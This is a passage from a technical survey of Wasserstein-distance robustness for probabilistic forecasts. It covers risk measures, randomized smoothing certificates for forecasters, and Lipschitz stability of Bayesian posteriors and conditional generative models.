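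A forecast made of samples has no density. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) gives it one by replacing each sample with a narrow normal distribution of standard deviation τ, and shows that this moves the forecast by at most 0.8τ in W1. Blurring both the original and the perturbed forecast in this way also turns the step at a threshold into a smooth curve with slope at most 0.4/τ, so the probability of crossing any threshold changes by at most 0.4 W1/τ. With τ = 1, the two water-level forecasts give probabilities of 46 and 54 per cent for exceeding 100, instead of 0 and 100 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use, because if the original forecasts really were precise to a tenth of a centimetre, blurring loses that precision.

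### Rare disasters

Suppose a model forecasts no loss, and a perturbation changes the forecast to either a sure loss of 1 euro or a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 euros. W1 between the original and perturbed forecasts is 1 in both cases, because moving a thousandth of the probability mass a thousand times as far gives the same distance. The expected loss is also 1 euro in both cases, so someone who cares only about expected loss can treat the two changes as equivalent, but an insurer would object because it also cares about rare, large losses.

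Insurers and banks often use the expected shortfall at level α, which is the average loss over the worst 1 − α of cases. In terms of quantiles, it is the integral of F⁻¹(u) from α to 1, divided by 1 − α. The integral of the quantile gap over the tail cannot exceed the integral over all levels, which is W1, so

|ES_α(P) − ES_α(Q)| ≤ W1(P, Q) / (1 − α).

Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, give a different proof of the same inequality, starting from the definition of expected shortfall as the minimum of a family of expected values. At the 99 per cent level the factor is 100, and the rare disaster attains it. The worst 1 per cent of cases includes the 0.1 per cent that lose 1,000 euros and another 0.9 per cent that lose nothing, so the expected shortfall is 100 euros, compared with 1 euro for the sure loss.

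A bank that wants its expected shortfall at 99 per cent to change by at most 50 euros therefore has to set ε at 0.5 euros, which is demanding but possible. Without further assumptions, no ε guarantees a limit like this for a single percentile, such as the 99th percentile of losses, because it can jump just as the median could in the contract example.

The 2-Wasserstein distance, W2, distinguishes the two cases. It averages squared distances before taking the root, so moving probability a long way counts for more. The sure loss is still at distance 1 from no loss, but the rare disaster is at distance 31.6. Ernst, Pichler and Sprungk (2020), in *Wasserstein Sensitivity of Risk and Uncertainty Propagation*, show that with W2 the factor for expected shortfall is only 1/√(1 − α), or 10 at the 99 per cent level. W2 is never smaller than W1, so a limit on W2 implies the same limit on W1 and all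 its consequences. However, a limit on W2 is harder to prove for a given model, and it is not meaningful for a forecast with infinite variance, such as a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom.

### The same changes under other distances

The table compares five distances on the examples above and on two pairs of normal distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence here averages over the old forecast. The squared gap is the integral of (F − G)² from the section on accuracy.

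| Change in the forecast | W1 | W2 | Kullback–Leibler | Total variation | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1, mean up by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.01, mean up by 1 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Certain 99.9 to certain 100.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | infinite | 1 | 0.2 |
| No loss to a sure loss of 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| No loss to a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 | 1 | 31.6 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

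For the two pairs of normal distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the spread, as the Rényi divergence did in the previous section. A model that becomes more confident as it learns would look less and less robust under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, even if its forecasts moved no further than before.

The last row shows a weakness of the squared gap, and so of CRPS. If the true distribution contains the rare disaster and the forecast leaves it out, the expected score is worse by only 0.001. Total variation is just as small. The divergence is 0.001 when averaged over the forecast without the disaster, but infinite when averaged over the forecast with it, because the forecast of no loss assigns zero probability to an event that has some probability under the other. The infinite value is useful to someone who must be prepared for supposedly impossible events, and W1 does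 not provide that information.

Total variation also handles the threshold problem. Ernst and colleagues define it as the largest difference in probability over all events, so if it is at most 0.01, no event changes in probability by more than one percentage point. When one compares joint distributions, this includes events that depend on the whole path. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a divergence of 0.0002 gives the same one-point guarantee. W1 gives a comparable guarantee only if the outcomes are discrete or a density is bounded.

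Total variation and the divergence also do not depend on units. When Cumings-Menon and colleagues double the scale of two normal forecasts, the divergence between them stays the same and W2 doubles, as W1 would. They prefer a distance that grows with the scale, but concede that this is a matter of taste and cite another author who requires a good measure to be invariant. In practice, the same limit on total variation can be used for exchange rates and electricity load, whereas the meaning of a W1 limit of 5 depends on the units and scale of the series.

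Total variation does not limit costs unless the outcomes are bounded. If the rare loss is a thousand times larger, at a million euros, total variation stays at 0.001 while the expected loss rises from 1 euro to 1,000. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) bounds the change in expected shortfall using the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, which is never more than total variation. At level α, the change is at most that gap times the range of possible outcomes, divided by 1 − α. With a gap of 0.001 and losses between 0 and 1,000 euros, expected shortfall at the 99 per cent level can change by at most 100 euros, which is the change the rare disaster produces. If losses can reach a million euros, the limit is 100,000 euros.

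A limit on the mean squared loss can replace a limit on the range. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) derives the bound for the pair used here, a certain loss of zero and a small chance p of a large loss. If the mean squared loss is at most M, the large loss is at most √(M/p), and expected shortfall changes by at most √(Mp)/(1 − α), as long as p is no larger than 1 − α. For M = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the largest change is again 100 euros. If the large loss becomes a hundred times rarer, it can be only ten times larger, so the largest change falls to 10 euros.

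### Classes without an order

Like the credit cards in the previous section, image labels such as "cat", "dog" and "truck" have no natural order. To apply W1 to an image classifier's probabilities, someone first has to choose a distance between the labels.

The neutral choice is to set the distance between any two different labels to 1. Suppose the probabilities change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The best transport plan leaves the shared 0.8 of the mass in place and moves the remaining 0.2 from "cat" to "truck", so W1 and total variation are both 0.2. Ernst and colleagues note that the two are always equal under this choice. W1 therefore adds no information beyond total variation here, and Pinot and colleagues' view that total variation fits classification best also applies to W1.

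Numbering the labels 1, 2 and 3 and using the distance on the number line would be misleading, because W1 would then depend on the order of the labels. The same change has a W1 of 0.4 when "cat" and "truck" are two steps apart. Listing "truck" before "dog" lowers it to 0.2, although the model has not changed.

W1 differs from total variation once the user can say which mistakes are worse. Suppose the distance between "cat" and "dog" is set to 1 and the distance from either to "truck" is set to 5. Moving 0.2 of the mass from "cat" to "truck" then gives a W1 of 1, while moving it from "cat" to "dog" gives 0.2. Total variation is 0.2 in both cases. The added information comes entirely from the chosen distances, so a bound on W1 is only as meaningful as they are. For ordered grades such as credit ratings, the order only partly determines these distances. AA lies between AAA and A, but the order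 doesn't fix how far apart they are, so two banks with different loss figures for each downgrade could measure the same model and get different values of ε.

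## Guarantees from adding noise to the input

A limit on W1 is useful only if someone can prove that a forecaster meets it. This is hard to prove directly for a neural network, and Yoon and colleagues note that methods that control the Lipschitz constant by constraining the network itself have worked only for models of moderate size. Randomized smoothing instead modifies the forecaster by adding random noise to the input many times and pooling the resulting predictive distributions. The pooled forecast changes gradually with the input, even if the original network's forecast changes abruptly.

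### Pooling the forecasts

The algorithm of Yoon and colleagues is for models that draw sample paths. It adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every past value, runs the model on this noisy history and keeps one path. It repeats this with fresh noise until it has as many paths as the user wants (100 in their experiments), and these paths together form the smoothed forecast. The algorithm doesn't require retraining the model or access to its weights.

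Write Fₓ(r) for the probability, under the model's forecast from history x, of an outcome of at most r. The smoothed forecast has the cumulative distribution function

Gₓ(r) = E Fₓ₊σZ(r),

where Z is a vector of independent standard normal values, one for each past value.

Suppose a crude model uses only today's sales to make its forecast for tomorrow, which is 100 crates with certainty if today's sales are below 110 and 200 crates with certainty otherwise. Raising today's sales from 109.9 to 110 moves its forecast by 100 crates. With σ = 5, the same change raises the smoothed forecast's probability of 200 crates from 49.2 to 50 per cent, which moves the forecast by only 0.8 crates in W1.

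The algorithm pools distributions instead of averaging values. At 110, averaging would give 150 crates for certain, which the model never forecasts. Averaging also removes uncertainty that belongs in the forecast. If every path has a standard deviation of 5 at some horizon, the average of 100 independent paths has a standard deviation of 0.5. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) average this way in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. Their models predict where a car will go by drawing a set of possible trajectories, and their formula averages 20 such sets, path by path. If the draws are independent, the spread of the result is about 4.5 times too small. That may not matter for their purpose of reducing the error of the predicted positions, but the guarantees below are for pooled forecasts.

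### The bound on small changes

Theorem 1 of Yoon and colleagues limits how fast the smoothed forecast can move:

lim sup W1(Gₓ, Gₓ₊δ) / ‖δ‖ ≤ (1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(Gₓ(r))) dr, as ‖δ‖ → 0,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and the integral runs over all outcomes r. (The theorem requires the integral to stay bounded near x.) The integrand looks forbidding, but it depends only on the probability p = Gₓ(r). It is 0.40 at p = 0.5, 0.18 at 0.1 or 0.9, 0.03 at 0.01 or 0.99, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Only those levels r that the outcome might fall on either side of add to the bound.

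For the proof, fix one level r. Fₓ(r) is then a function of the history with values between 0 and 1, and smoothing averages it over the noise. If the input moves in some direction, given by a vector u of length 1, the average changes at the rate

(1/σ) E[Fₓ₊σZ(r) · (u·Z)].

The factor u·Z, the component of the noise in the direction of movement, comes from differentiating the normal density. For a given average p, the rate is largest for the function that equals 1 where u·Z is largest and 0 everywhere else, with the boundary set so that the average is p. Since u·Z is standard normal, this maximum rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. By the area formula for W1, integrating the absolute change in Gₓ(r) over all r gives the distance.

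The middle step also applies outside forecasting. Yoon and colleagues take it from work on image classifiers, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing certifies the expected value of any bounded function. Here, that function is the probability of falling below r.

For the crude sales model, Gₓ(r) is constant between 100 and 200 crates, so the integral is 100 times a single value. When today's sales are 110, the integral is 39.9, and dividing by σ = 5 gives a bound of about 8 crates of movement in the output per crate of change in the input. The bound is exact here because the model's jump from 100 to 200 is the worst-case function in the proof.

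### Larger changes

The theorem applies in the limit of very small perturbations, and the slope at one input can be very different from the slope further away. If today's sales are 85 crates, five standard deviations of noise below the jump, the same model has a slope of 0.00003. The largest allowed perturbation, 25, takes the input to 110, where half of the probability has moved from 100 to 200 crates, so W1 is 50. Multiplying the slope at 85 by 25 gives an estimate of less than 0.001.

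One remedy is to apply the same worst-case reasoning along the whole path from x to x + δ. If Gₓ(r) = p, then after a perturbation of length at most η the probability lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − η/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η/σ).

This holds for budgets of any size and for any forecaster, and it also limits quantiles, which a bound on W1 alone does not. With a budget of half the noise, η = σ/2, the new median lies between the old 31st and 69th percentiles. A warehouse that stocks up to the 95th percentile will stock to a level between the old 87th and 98th percentiles. For a normal forecast with mean 100 and standard deviation 5, its order stays between 105.7 and 110.7 units. For the firm waiting to hear about its large contract, the range for the median still runs from about 100 to about 200, because the forecast puts almost no probability between those values.

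Yoon and colleagues take another route, through the tails. Their Lemma 2 assumes a function H such that, for every possible history, the forecast gives outcomes of absolute size r or more a probability of at most H(r). If H has a finite integral, then for all x and δ

W1(Gₓ, Gₓ₊δ) ≤ C‖δ‖, with C = (1/σ) · E‖Z‖ · ∫₀^∞ H(r) dr.

Their Lemma 3 adds that such an H exists whenever the model's mean and variance are bounded over all inputs. Corollary 4 then applies the result to each horizon of a multi-horizon forecast, which makes the smoothed forecaster ε–η robust with ε = Cη, at every input and for every budget. (A model whose mean is 0.9 times today's sales doesn't qualify, since that mean has no upper limit. Capping it would be enough.)

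The constant C can be very large, however. One example is a forecaster that takes 96 past values as input, as in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues on electricity and road traffic, and whose forecasts always have a mean between 80 and 120 crates and a standard deviation of at most 10. With σ = 5, the tail function in the proof of Lemma 3 is 1 up to r = 1 and then (120² + 10²)/r², which integrates to 14,501. C is then about 28,000 crates of distance between forecasts per crate of change in the input. No two forecasts of this model can be more than about 45 crates apart, so the certificate is uninformative unless the budget is below 0.002 crates.

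Part of the excess comes from E‖Z‖, which grows like the square root of the length of the history and is 9.8 for 96 values. This avoidable growth arises because the proof of Lemma 2 replaces |u·Z|, the size of the noise component along the perturbation, with the norm of the whole noise vector. That component is standard normal for any history length, so |u·Z| averages √(2/π), about 0.80. Keeping |u·Z| removes the dependence on length and lowers C to about 2,300.

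The rest comes from the crude tail function, which even depends on whether the shop counts crates or bottles. Duality avoids it. Choose a fixed value c, and let B be the largest average distance from c that the forecast can have under any history. For c = 100, B is at most √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 crates. Any statistic of the outcome with slope at most 1, shifted so that it is 0 at c, then has an expected value between −B and B for every history. The rate formula from the proof of Theorem 1 limits how fast its smoothed expected value can change, and since this is true of every such statistic,

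W1(Gₓ, Gₓ₊δ) ≤ √(2/π) · (B/σ) · ‖δ‖.

The constant is now 3.6 crates per crate, calculated by starting from the published proof. Yoon and colleagues only remark that C can be smaller if one uses Theorem 1 for moderate outcomes and the tail function for extreme ones. The duality version also works equally well when the outcome is a whole path and B is the average distance from a fixed path, in which case it bounds W1 between joint distributions as well as at each horizon.

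### Why uncertain forecasts get loose bounds

If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation s, then Φ⁻¹(Gₓ(r)) is (r − mean)/s, and the integral in Theorem 1 equals s. The bound on the slope is then s/σ, so a small perturbation of length η can move the forecast by at most η/σ times its standard deviation.

Consider a linear forecaster. It multiplies the past values by fixed weights, whose Euclidean length is 1, and adds normal uncertainty of its own with standard deviation s₀. Its true slope is 1, because the worst perturbation of length η shifts the mean by η and leaves the spread alone. Smoothing adds the variance of the noise, so s² = s₀² + σ², and the bound from Theorem 1 is

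√(1 + s₀²/σ²).

If the model predicts no uncertainty, the bound is 1, which is exact. With s₀ = 5 and σ = 0.5, it is about 10. A forecaster that returns the same normal distribution with standard deviation 5 for every input also gets a bound of 10, although its true slope is 0. These figures are calculated from the theorem, and Yoon and colleagues do not discuss the effect.

A better proof would not help as long as the bound uses only the pooled forecast. For example, a model might predict 10 times today's sales with certainty. With σ = 0.5, the noise alone gives its smoothed forecast a standard deviation of 5. At an input where the means agree, this pooled forecast is identical to that of the model that ignores its input. A bound computed from the pooled distribution is therefore the same for both models, and it must be large enough to hold for the one with a slope of 10.

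More noise tightens the bound but widens the forecast, as the table shows for the linear forecaster with s₀ = 5. The last column gives the rise in expected CRPS, assuming the unsmoothed forecast is correct.

| Noise σ | Standard deviation after smoothing | Bound on the slope (true value 1) | Rise in expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.02 | 10.05 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 5.39 | 2.69 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 7.07 | 1.41 | 3.5% |
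| 10 | 11.18 | 1.12 | 23% |

Adding noise about as large as the forecast's own uncertainty seems like a good tradeoff here. But a linear model works well with noisy inputs, and we can't assume that a neural network would.

### Several series at once

Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, extend smoothing to models that forecast d related series together, such as the electricity use of ten customers. Gₓ(r) is now the probability that every series stays at or below its own level in the list r. Their certificate is

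|Gₓ(r) − Gₓ₊δ(r)| ≤ √d · ‖δ‖ / σ, for every r and every δ,

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of all the changes, over all series and past steps. It holds for perturbations of any size, which they point out as an advantage over Theorem 1. But it limits a gap between probabilities and not W1. For a single series whose outcomes all lie in a range of width D, W1 is at most D times the gap. Without a limit on the range, the certificate says nothing about W1.

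The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of the smoothed forecast. One equation defines it as the expected value of the model's output over the noise, and the algorithm accordingly averages sampled outputs, but the next equation pools the output distributions. The certificate holds only for the pooled version. Suppose a model repeats the one past value it sees. The average of 100 noisy outputs has a standard deviation of σ/10, so a small change δ in the input can change the probability of falling below some level by about 4δ/σ. The certificate for a single series allows a change of only δ/σ.

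There is also a slip in the proof, though a harmless one. It counts d noise values where there are d for every past step, so for ten series and 96 steps the factor √d = 3.2 should have been 31. As with Lemma 2, no such factor is needed. Moving the centre of the noise by δ changes the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 by at most

2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1,

which is the total variation between two normal distributions whose centres are ‖δ‖ apart. This never exceeds 0.4‖δ‖/σ, so the certificate of Liu and colleagues is correct with room to spare.

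The probability of any event is such a function, including events that depend on the whole path. A perturbation half as long as σ can therefore change the probability that a limit order goes through by at most 20 percentage points, whereas a limit on W1 does not bound this change. Smoothing guarantees more than the ε–η definition requires when the perturbation is small compared with the noise. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the perturbation could be much larger than the noise. They used noise of 10 per cent of each past value, while the attacker could change a value by up to half of the largest past value. One change of that size is at least five times the noise, so the limit on the change in probability is 99 percentage points or more.

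### Certificates for single numbers

Most recent work on smoothing outside classification concerns models that predict one number. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, average the model's output over the noise and bound how far this average can move. They use the variance v of the noisy outputs and the slope k of the average at the input. For a perturbation of length at most η, the average moves by at most

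kη + √(v − σ²k²) · √(exp(η²/σ²) − 1 − η²/σ²).

The first term is the change a linear model would produce. The second allows for curvature and is zero for a linear model, because v then equals σ²k². If one knows only the variance v, the bound is √v · √(exp(η²/σ²) − 1).

They tested the method on a network that estimates a handwritten digit's angle of rotation. For each image, they looked for the largest perturbation, measured over all pixels, for which the estimate provably changes by no more than 10 degrees. The average over 100 images was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for an earlier method, α-smoothing, which checks what share of the noisy outputs falls within an acceptable range. Zhang and Frank object that this range is centred on the original model's prediction, although the user receives the smoothed prediction.

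Their own certificates use values of v and k estimated from samples. The confidence intervals for these estimates are only approximate, and they acknowledge that the certificates are not guaranteed to be strictly valid. When they attacked the certified model, the attack succeeded with a perturbation smaller than the certified size on 2 of the 100 images. It succeeded within its search range on 82 images, and the perturbation needed for these averaged 3.4 times the certified size.

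Other methods take the median of the noisy outputs, as *FS-IQA* (2025) notes in a review of defences for models that score image quality. The median is less sensitive to outliers than the average, and the quantile limits given earlier apply to it directly.

None of these certificates limits W1 between predictive distributions, but Zhang and Frank's variance bound can be turned into one that does. The probability Fₓ(r) is a single number for each level r, so the bound applies to it, and integrating over r gives

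W1(Gₓ, Gₓ₊δ) ≤ √(exp(η²/σ²) − 1) · ∫ SD[Fₓ₊σZ(r)] dr,

where SD is the standard deviation over the noise. For a forecaster that ignores its input this is 0, as it should be. For the linear forecaster with s₀ = 5 and σ = 0.5, a budget of 0.5 gives about 0.66, while the true movement is 0.5 and Theorem 1 allows 5.0. The improvement comes from using the whole predictive distribution of each noisy run, whereas the algorithm of Yoon and colleagues keeps one path per run and so can't tell the model's own uncertainty from its reaction to the noise. The advantage is not universal. For a linear forecaster that states no uncertainty, Theorem 1 is exact and this bound is about 1.6 times too large.

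### Costs

A network trained on clean histories may forecast badly from noisy ones. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, smoothing with noise of 50 per cent raised the error of one-hour-ahead traffic forecasts on clean inputs from 14.6 to 19.6 per cent of the total traffic. With noise of 10 per cent, the error of the electricity forecasts fell slightly, from 7.1 to 6.6 per cent. Yoon and colleagues recommend training the model on noisy data as well.

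The kind of noise also matters. Schumann and colleagues compared noise on a car's recorded positions, which can produce turns that no car could make, with noise on its steering and acceleration. For one model on data from German roundabouts, position noise of 25 centimetres raised the average error on clean inputs from 0.54 to 1.50 metres, while comparable noise on the controls lowered it to 0.49. For another model on the same data, position noise did less harm. Theorem 1 allows either kind, because the noise can be added in any invertible representation of the history, provided that perturbations are measured in the same representation.

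In their attack experiments, Yoon and colleagues made the noise proportional to each past value, which does not quite fit the theorem's requirement that the noise have a fixed size. A defender sees only the altered history, so an attack also changes the size of the noise. With noise of 50 per cent, a value of 100 gets noise of 50, but if an attacker raises the value to 120, it gets noise of 60. For a positive series, adding normal noise to the logarithms would avoid the problem.

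Smoothing also requires running the model many times. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. Using fewer runs makes it more likely that one claims robustness wrongly or fails to establish robustness that exists. A model that returns all its quantiles in one run becomes a hundred times slower if it needs a hundred noisy histories. This may be one reason certificates are scarce for large pretrained forecasters. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) lists certified robustness for these models as future work.

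A finite number of paths also gives only an estimate of the integral in Theorem 1, and that estimate can be too low. If the smoothed forecast includes a 0.1 per cent chance of a loss of 10,000 euros and otherwise no loss, the integral is about 34 euros. Nine times out of ten, the loss does not appear in any of 100 paths, and the estimate is then 0. A proper certificate requires a known range of outcomes and an allowance for sampling error. With 100 paths, the standard allowance at 95 per cent confidence is 13.6 percentage points at every level. Suppose sales must lie between 0 and 200 crates and all the paths fall between 75 and 125. The 150 crates of the range without paths can then add as much as 33 to the integral, although the integral for a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 10 is only 10. With 10,000 paths, each crate of the range without paths adds at most 0.035 instead of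 0.22.

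## Guarantees for posteriors and generative models without added noise

Randomized smoothing alters a forecaster so that its forecast changes gradually with the input. Some maps from inputs to distributions already change gradually because of their structure. Suppose a river's level, in centimetres above or below its usual level, has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 before anyone measures it, called the prior. A gauge then reads the level with a normal error of standard deviation 1. Given a reading y, the distribution of the level, called the posterior, is normal with mean 0.9y and standard deviation 0.95. The factor 0.9 is the prior variance divided by the sum of the two variances, 9/(9 + 1).

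The width of the posterior does not depend on the reading. Two readings that differ by 1 cm therefore give posteriors 0.9 cm apart in W1, and the Lipschitz constant is exactly 0.9.

### The correct answer moves too

The posterior is the correct answer in this example, so a model that reacted less to the gauge would be wrong. Let P and P′ be the correct distributions for two inputs, and Q and Q′ the model's. By the triangle inequality,

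W1(P, P′) ≤ W1(P, Q) + W1(Q, Q′) + W1(Q′, P′).

If the correct distribution moves by D between two inputs and the model's prediction moves by at most ε, the model's errors at the two inputs add up to at least D − ε, so at least one of the errors is (D − ε)/2 or more. For readings of 0 and 10, D is 9 cm, so a model whose prediction moves by at most 1 cm is wrong by at least 4 cm at one of the two.

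Limiting the slope of the model's mean to at most 0.5 also increases the average error. The best available mean is then 0.5y, and its root-mean-square error is 1.58 cm instead of 0.95 cm.

Whether a less sensitive posterior is worth using depends on how the readings could be corrupted. The slope of 0.9 assumes an error with standard deviation 1. If someone may tamper with the gauge, and we model the tampering as a further normal error with standard deviation 2, the noise variance rises to 5 and the correct slope falls to 9/14, or 0.64. Requiring less sensitivity than the correct posterior has is therefore equivalent to assuming that the inputs are less reliable than in the original model.

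For other priors, the correct sensitivity can be much higher. As long as the gauge has a normal error with standard deviation s, a short calculation gives it exactly:

sensitivity at reading y = (variance of the posterior at y) / s².

As y rises, the log posterior density at level x changes at the rate x/s², plus a term that is the same for all x. The posterior mean therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance of x and x/s², which is the posterior variance divided by s². A higher y always shifts probability towards higher levels, so no mass moves down and W1 equals the change in the mean.

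Suppose the level is either −3 or 3, with equal probability, depending on whether a sluice upstream is closed or open. With s = 1 and a reading of 0, both levels are equally likely, and the posterior variance and the sensitivity are both 9. Changing the reading from 0 to 0.1 raises the probability of the higher level from 50 to 65 per cent.

The forecast changes quickly but continuously there, while the most probable level jumps from −3 to 3 as the reading crosses 0. Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023), in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*, use an example with two peaks to make the same point in favour of whole posteriors over point estimates. They add that the mean changes smoothly but can be a value that never occurs.

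### General conditions for a Lipschitz map

Few models have a posterior that can be written down explicitly. Dolera and Mainini (2020), in *Lipschitz continuity of probability kernels in the optimal transport framework*, instead give conditions on the density of a probability kernel, which is a map from inputs to distributions. Their main condition bounds the product of two quantities. The Fisher functional is the root-mean-square rate at which the log density changes with the input. The Poincaré constant is the smallest C such that the standard deviation of any smooth function of the outcome is at most C times the function's root-mean-square slope. If the product never exceeds K, the distribution moves by at most K per unit of input in the 2-Wasserstein distance, and hence also in W1.

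For the river with a normal prior, both quantities are 0.95 and their product is 0.9, so the bound is exact. In general, the theorem requires the outcomes to fill a connected region, with positive density there, and to have a finite second moment. It also requires some smoothness in the input.

The sluice example fails this test because the levels −3 and 3 are not connected. Putting a little probability in the gap meets the formal requirement but doesn't help much, because the Poincaré constant is then very large. A function that climbs from 0 to 1 only inside the gap has a standard deviation of about ½ but a tiny root-mean-square slope. The problem is partly due to the choice of distance, since moving a small probability p across 6 cm gives a W1 distance of 6p but a 2-Wasserstein distance of 6√p, which is far larger when p is small.

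Dolera and Mainini also give a condition for W1 alone, which uses the Poincaré constant of the prior instead of the posterior. For the normal prior, the value it gives is 3.1 at a reading of 0 and grows without limit as readings become more extreme, so the condition yields a constant only if the readings stay within a bounded range.

They warn that a change of variable can destroy the property. Suppose the quantity with mean 0.9y in the first example is the logarithm of a shop's sales. Mean sales are then exp(0.9y + 0.45). The slope of this function increases exponentially with y, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

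### Whether better data make the posterior more sensitive

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) covers a much wider class of problems, including those where the unknown is a function, such as the conductivity of rock at every point underground. Sprungk assumes that the prior has a finite second moment, that the likelihood is bounded, and that the log-likelihood changes with the data at a rate whose mean square under the prior is finite. The posterior then moves by at most a constant C_r times the change in the data, for all data of size at most r.

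The constant depends on the evidence Z, which is the average of the likelihood over the prior, with the likelihood scaled to have a maximum of 1. For a single unknown quantity, the constant is

2 × (standard deviation of the prior) × (root-mean-square rate) / Z²,

where Z is the smaller of the two values for the original and the changed data. For the river with a normal prior and readings near 0, this is 2 × 3 × 3 / 0.1 = 180, compared with a true sensitivity of 0.9. For readings near 10 it exceeds ten million, although the true sensitivity is still 0.9.

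If the gauge's error falls from 1 to 0.1, the constant near 0 rises from 180 to about 1.6 million, while the true sensitivity rises only from 0.9 to 0.999. A large increase in the bound therefore does not imply a similar increase in sensitivity.

Sprungk argues that a posterior becomes more sensitive to changes in the prior or the likelihood function as it becomes more concentrated. To see his construction for the prior, suppose an extremely accurate gauge reads 0. The normal prior puts 2.7 per cent of its probability within 0.1 cm of that value. If we move all of this probability to the single value 0.1 cm, the prior moves by only 0.0027 cm in W1, but the posterior moves from near 0 to near 0.1 cm, about 38 times as far. Repeating this with a radius of 0.01 cm and an even more accurate gauge raises the factor to about 380.

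More ordinary changes to the prior show the opposite pattern. Raising its mean by 1 cm moves the posterior by 0.1 cm with the original gauge and by 0.001 cm with the better one. Data usually override the prior, and the construction works because it removes the true value from the set of levels possible under the prior. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, add lower bounds to Sprungk's upper bounds and conclude that sensitivity to the prior or the likelihood will in general increase as the evidence falls to zero.

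For changes in the reading itself, the answer depends on the prior, by the variance formula. With a normal prior, the posterior variance shrinks along with the noise variance, and the sensitivity never exceeds 1. In the sluice example, however, the posterior variance at a reading of 0 stays at 9 no matter how accurate the gauge is. Halving the error from 1 to 0.5 therefore raises the sensitivity there from 9 to 36, but it also lowers the probability of a reading within 0.5 cm of 0 from 0.6 per cent to about 3 in ten million.

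If an attacker can change only one reading, taking several readings is more robust than taking a single, more accurate one. With ten independent readings and the normal prior, changing one of them by 1 cm moves the posterior by 0.1 cm.

The measured sensitivity also depends on the choice of distance. In total variation, the normal posterior moves by about 0.38 per centimetre for small changes when the gauge error is 1, and by about 4 when it is 0.1. The second figure is larger because the posterior is ten times narrower, even though it shifts by nearly the same amount in both cases.

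Whether a posterior counts as stable can depend on how one measures the change in the input. Sprungk discusses results known as Bayesian brittleness, according to which an arbitrarily small change in the likelihood model can move a posterior expectation to almost any value. Suppose that the recorded data, known to finite precision, had a probability of at most 0.001 under every possible value of the unknown. Changing the likelihood only for those data alters each distribution of the data by at most about 0.001 in total variation, but it can reverse the conclusion drawn from them. Sprungk avoids this problem in his theorems by holding the data fixed and comparing the likelihoods at those data, averaged over the prior.

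### Conditional generative models

A neural network trained to imitate a posterior may respond to its input quite differently from the posterior itself. The networks that Altekrüger and colleagues study take a reading y and a random draw z and return a sample G(y, z), so repeated draws of z give a predictive distribution. If the slope of G with respect to y is at most L for every z, then changing the reading from y to y′ moves the predictive distribution by at most L‖y − y′‖ in W1. The proof uses the same z for both readings, which is one possible transport plan and moves each sample by at most this distance.

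The proof only requires the slope of G in y to be bounded on average over z, which helps when z is normally distributed and rare draws produce steep slopes. But even the average slope can overstate how much the output distribution changes. For example, if z is a uniformly random angle and G(y, z) = cos(z + 100y), each sample changes rapidly with y, but the output distribution is the same for every y.

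A bound L on the generator's slope in y for every z limits more than W1. When the outcome is a single number, every quantile also moves by at most L‖y − y′‖, including the median and the 95th percentile, which can both move far even when W1 is small. However, such a generator cannot reproduce the posterior in the sluice example, because the median there jumps from −3 to 3.

Altekrüger and colleagues' main theorem concerns accuracy at one particular reading. Training makes the error small on average over readings, but a user has one reading and wants to know how wrong the model is there. Write t for the average W1 between the correct posterior and the model's distribution, C for the Lipschitz constant of the posterior, a for the probability density of the reading in question, d for the number of values in a reading, and V for the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The error at that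 reading is at most

(L + C)r + 2t / (V rᵈ a)

for any radius r that is small enough for the density to stay above a/2 within distance r. (The paper guarantees this with a limit on how steeply the density can change.)

The proof uses the ball of radius r around the reading in question. Readings fall in this ball with probability at least V rᵈ a/2, and the average error is at most t, so the error must be at most 2t/(V rᵈ a) somewhere in the ball. Otherwise, errors in the ball alone would bring the average above t. Moving from that point to the reading in question adds at most (L + C)r to the error, because the Lipschitz constants limit how fast the posterior and the model can change.

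With the best choice of r, the bound is proportional to t^(1/(d+1)). Halving it requires dividing the average error t by 4 for a single reading (d = 1), and by 2⁹⁷, or about 10²⁹, for a history of 96 values (d = 96). Altekrüger and colleagues acknowledge that their bound describes the worst case and is not always practical when the constants are large.

For the river with a normal prior, suppose a generator has L = 0.9 and an average error of 0.01 cm. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.76 cm at a reading of 0, but only at most 670 cm at a reading of 10, which is about three standard deviations from the mean of all readings. A model can be badly wrong on inputs that it rarely saw in training, and in experiments by Hong and colleagues, a common type of generator became unstable on such inputs.

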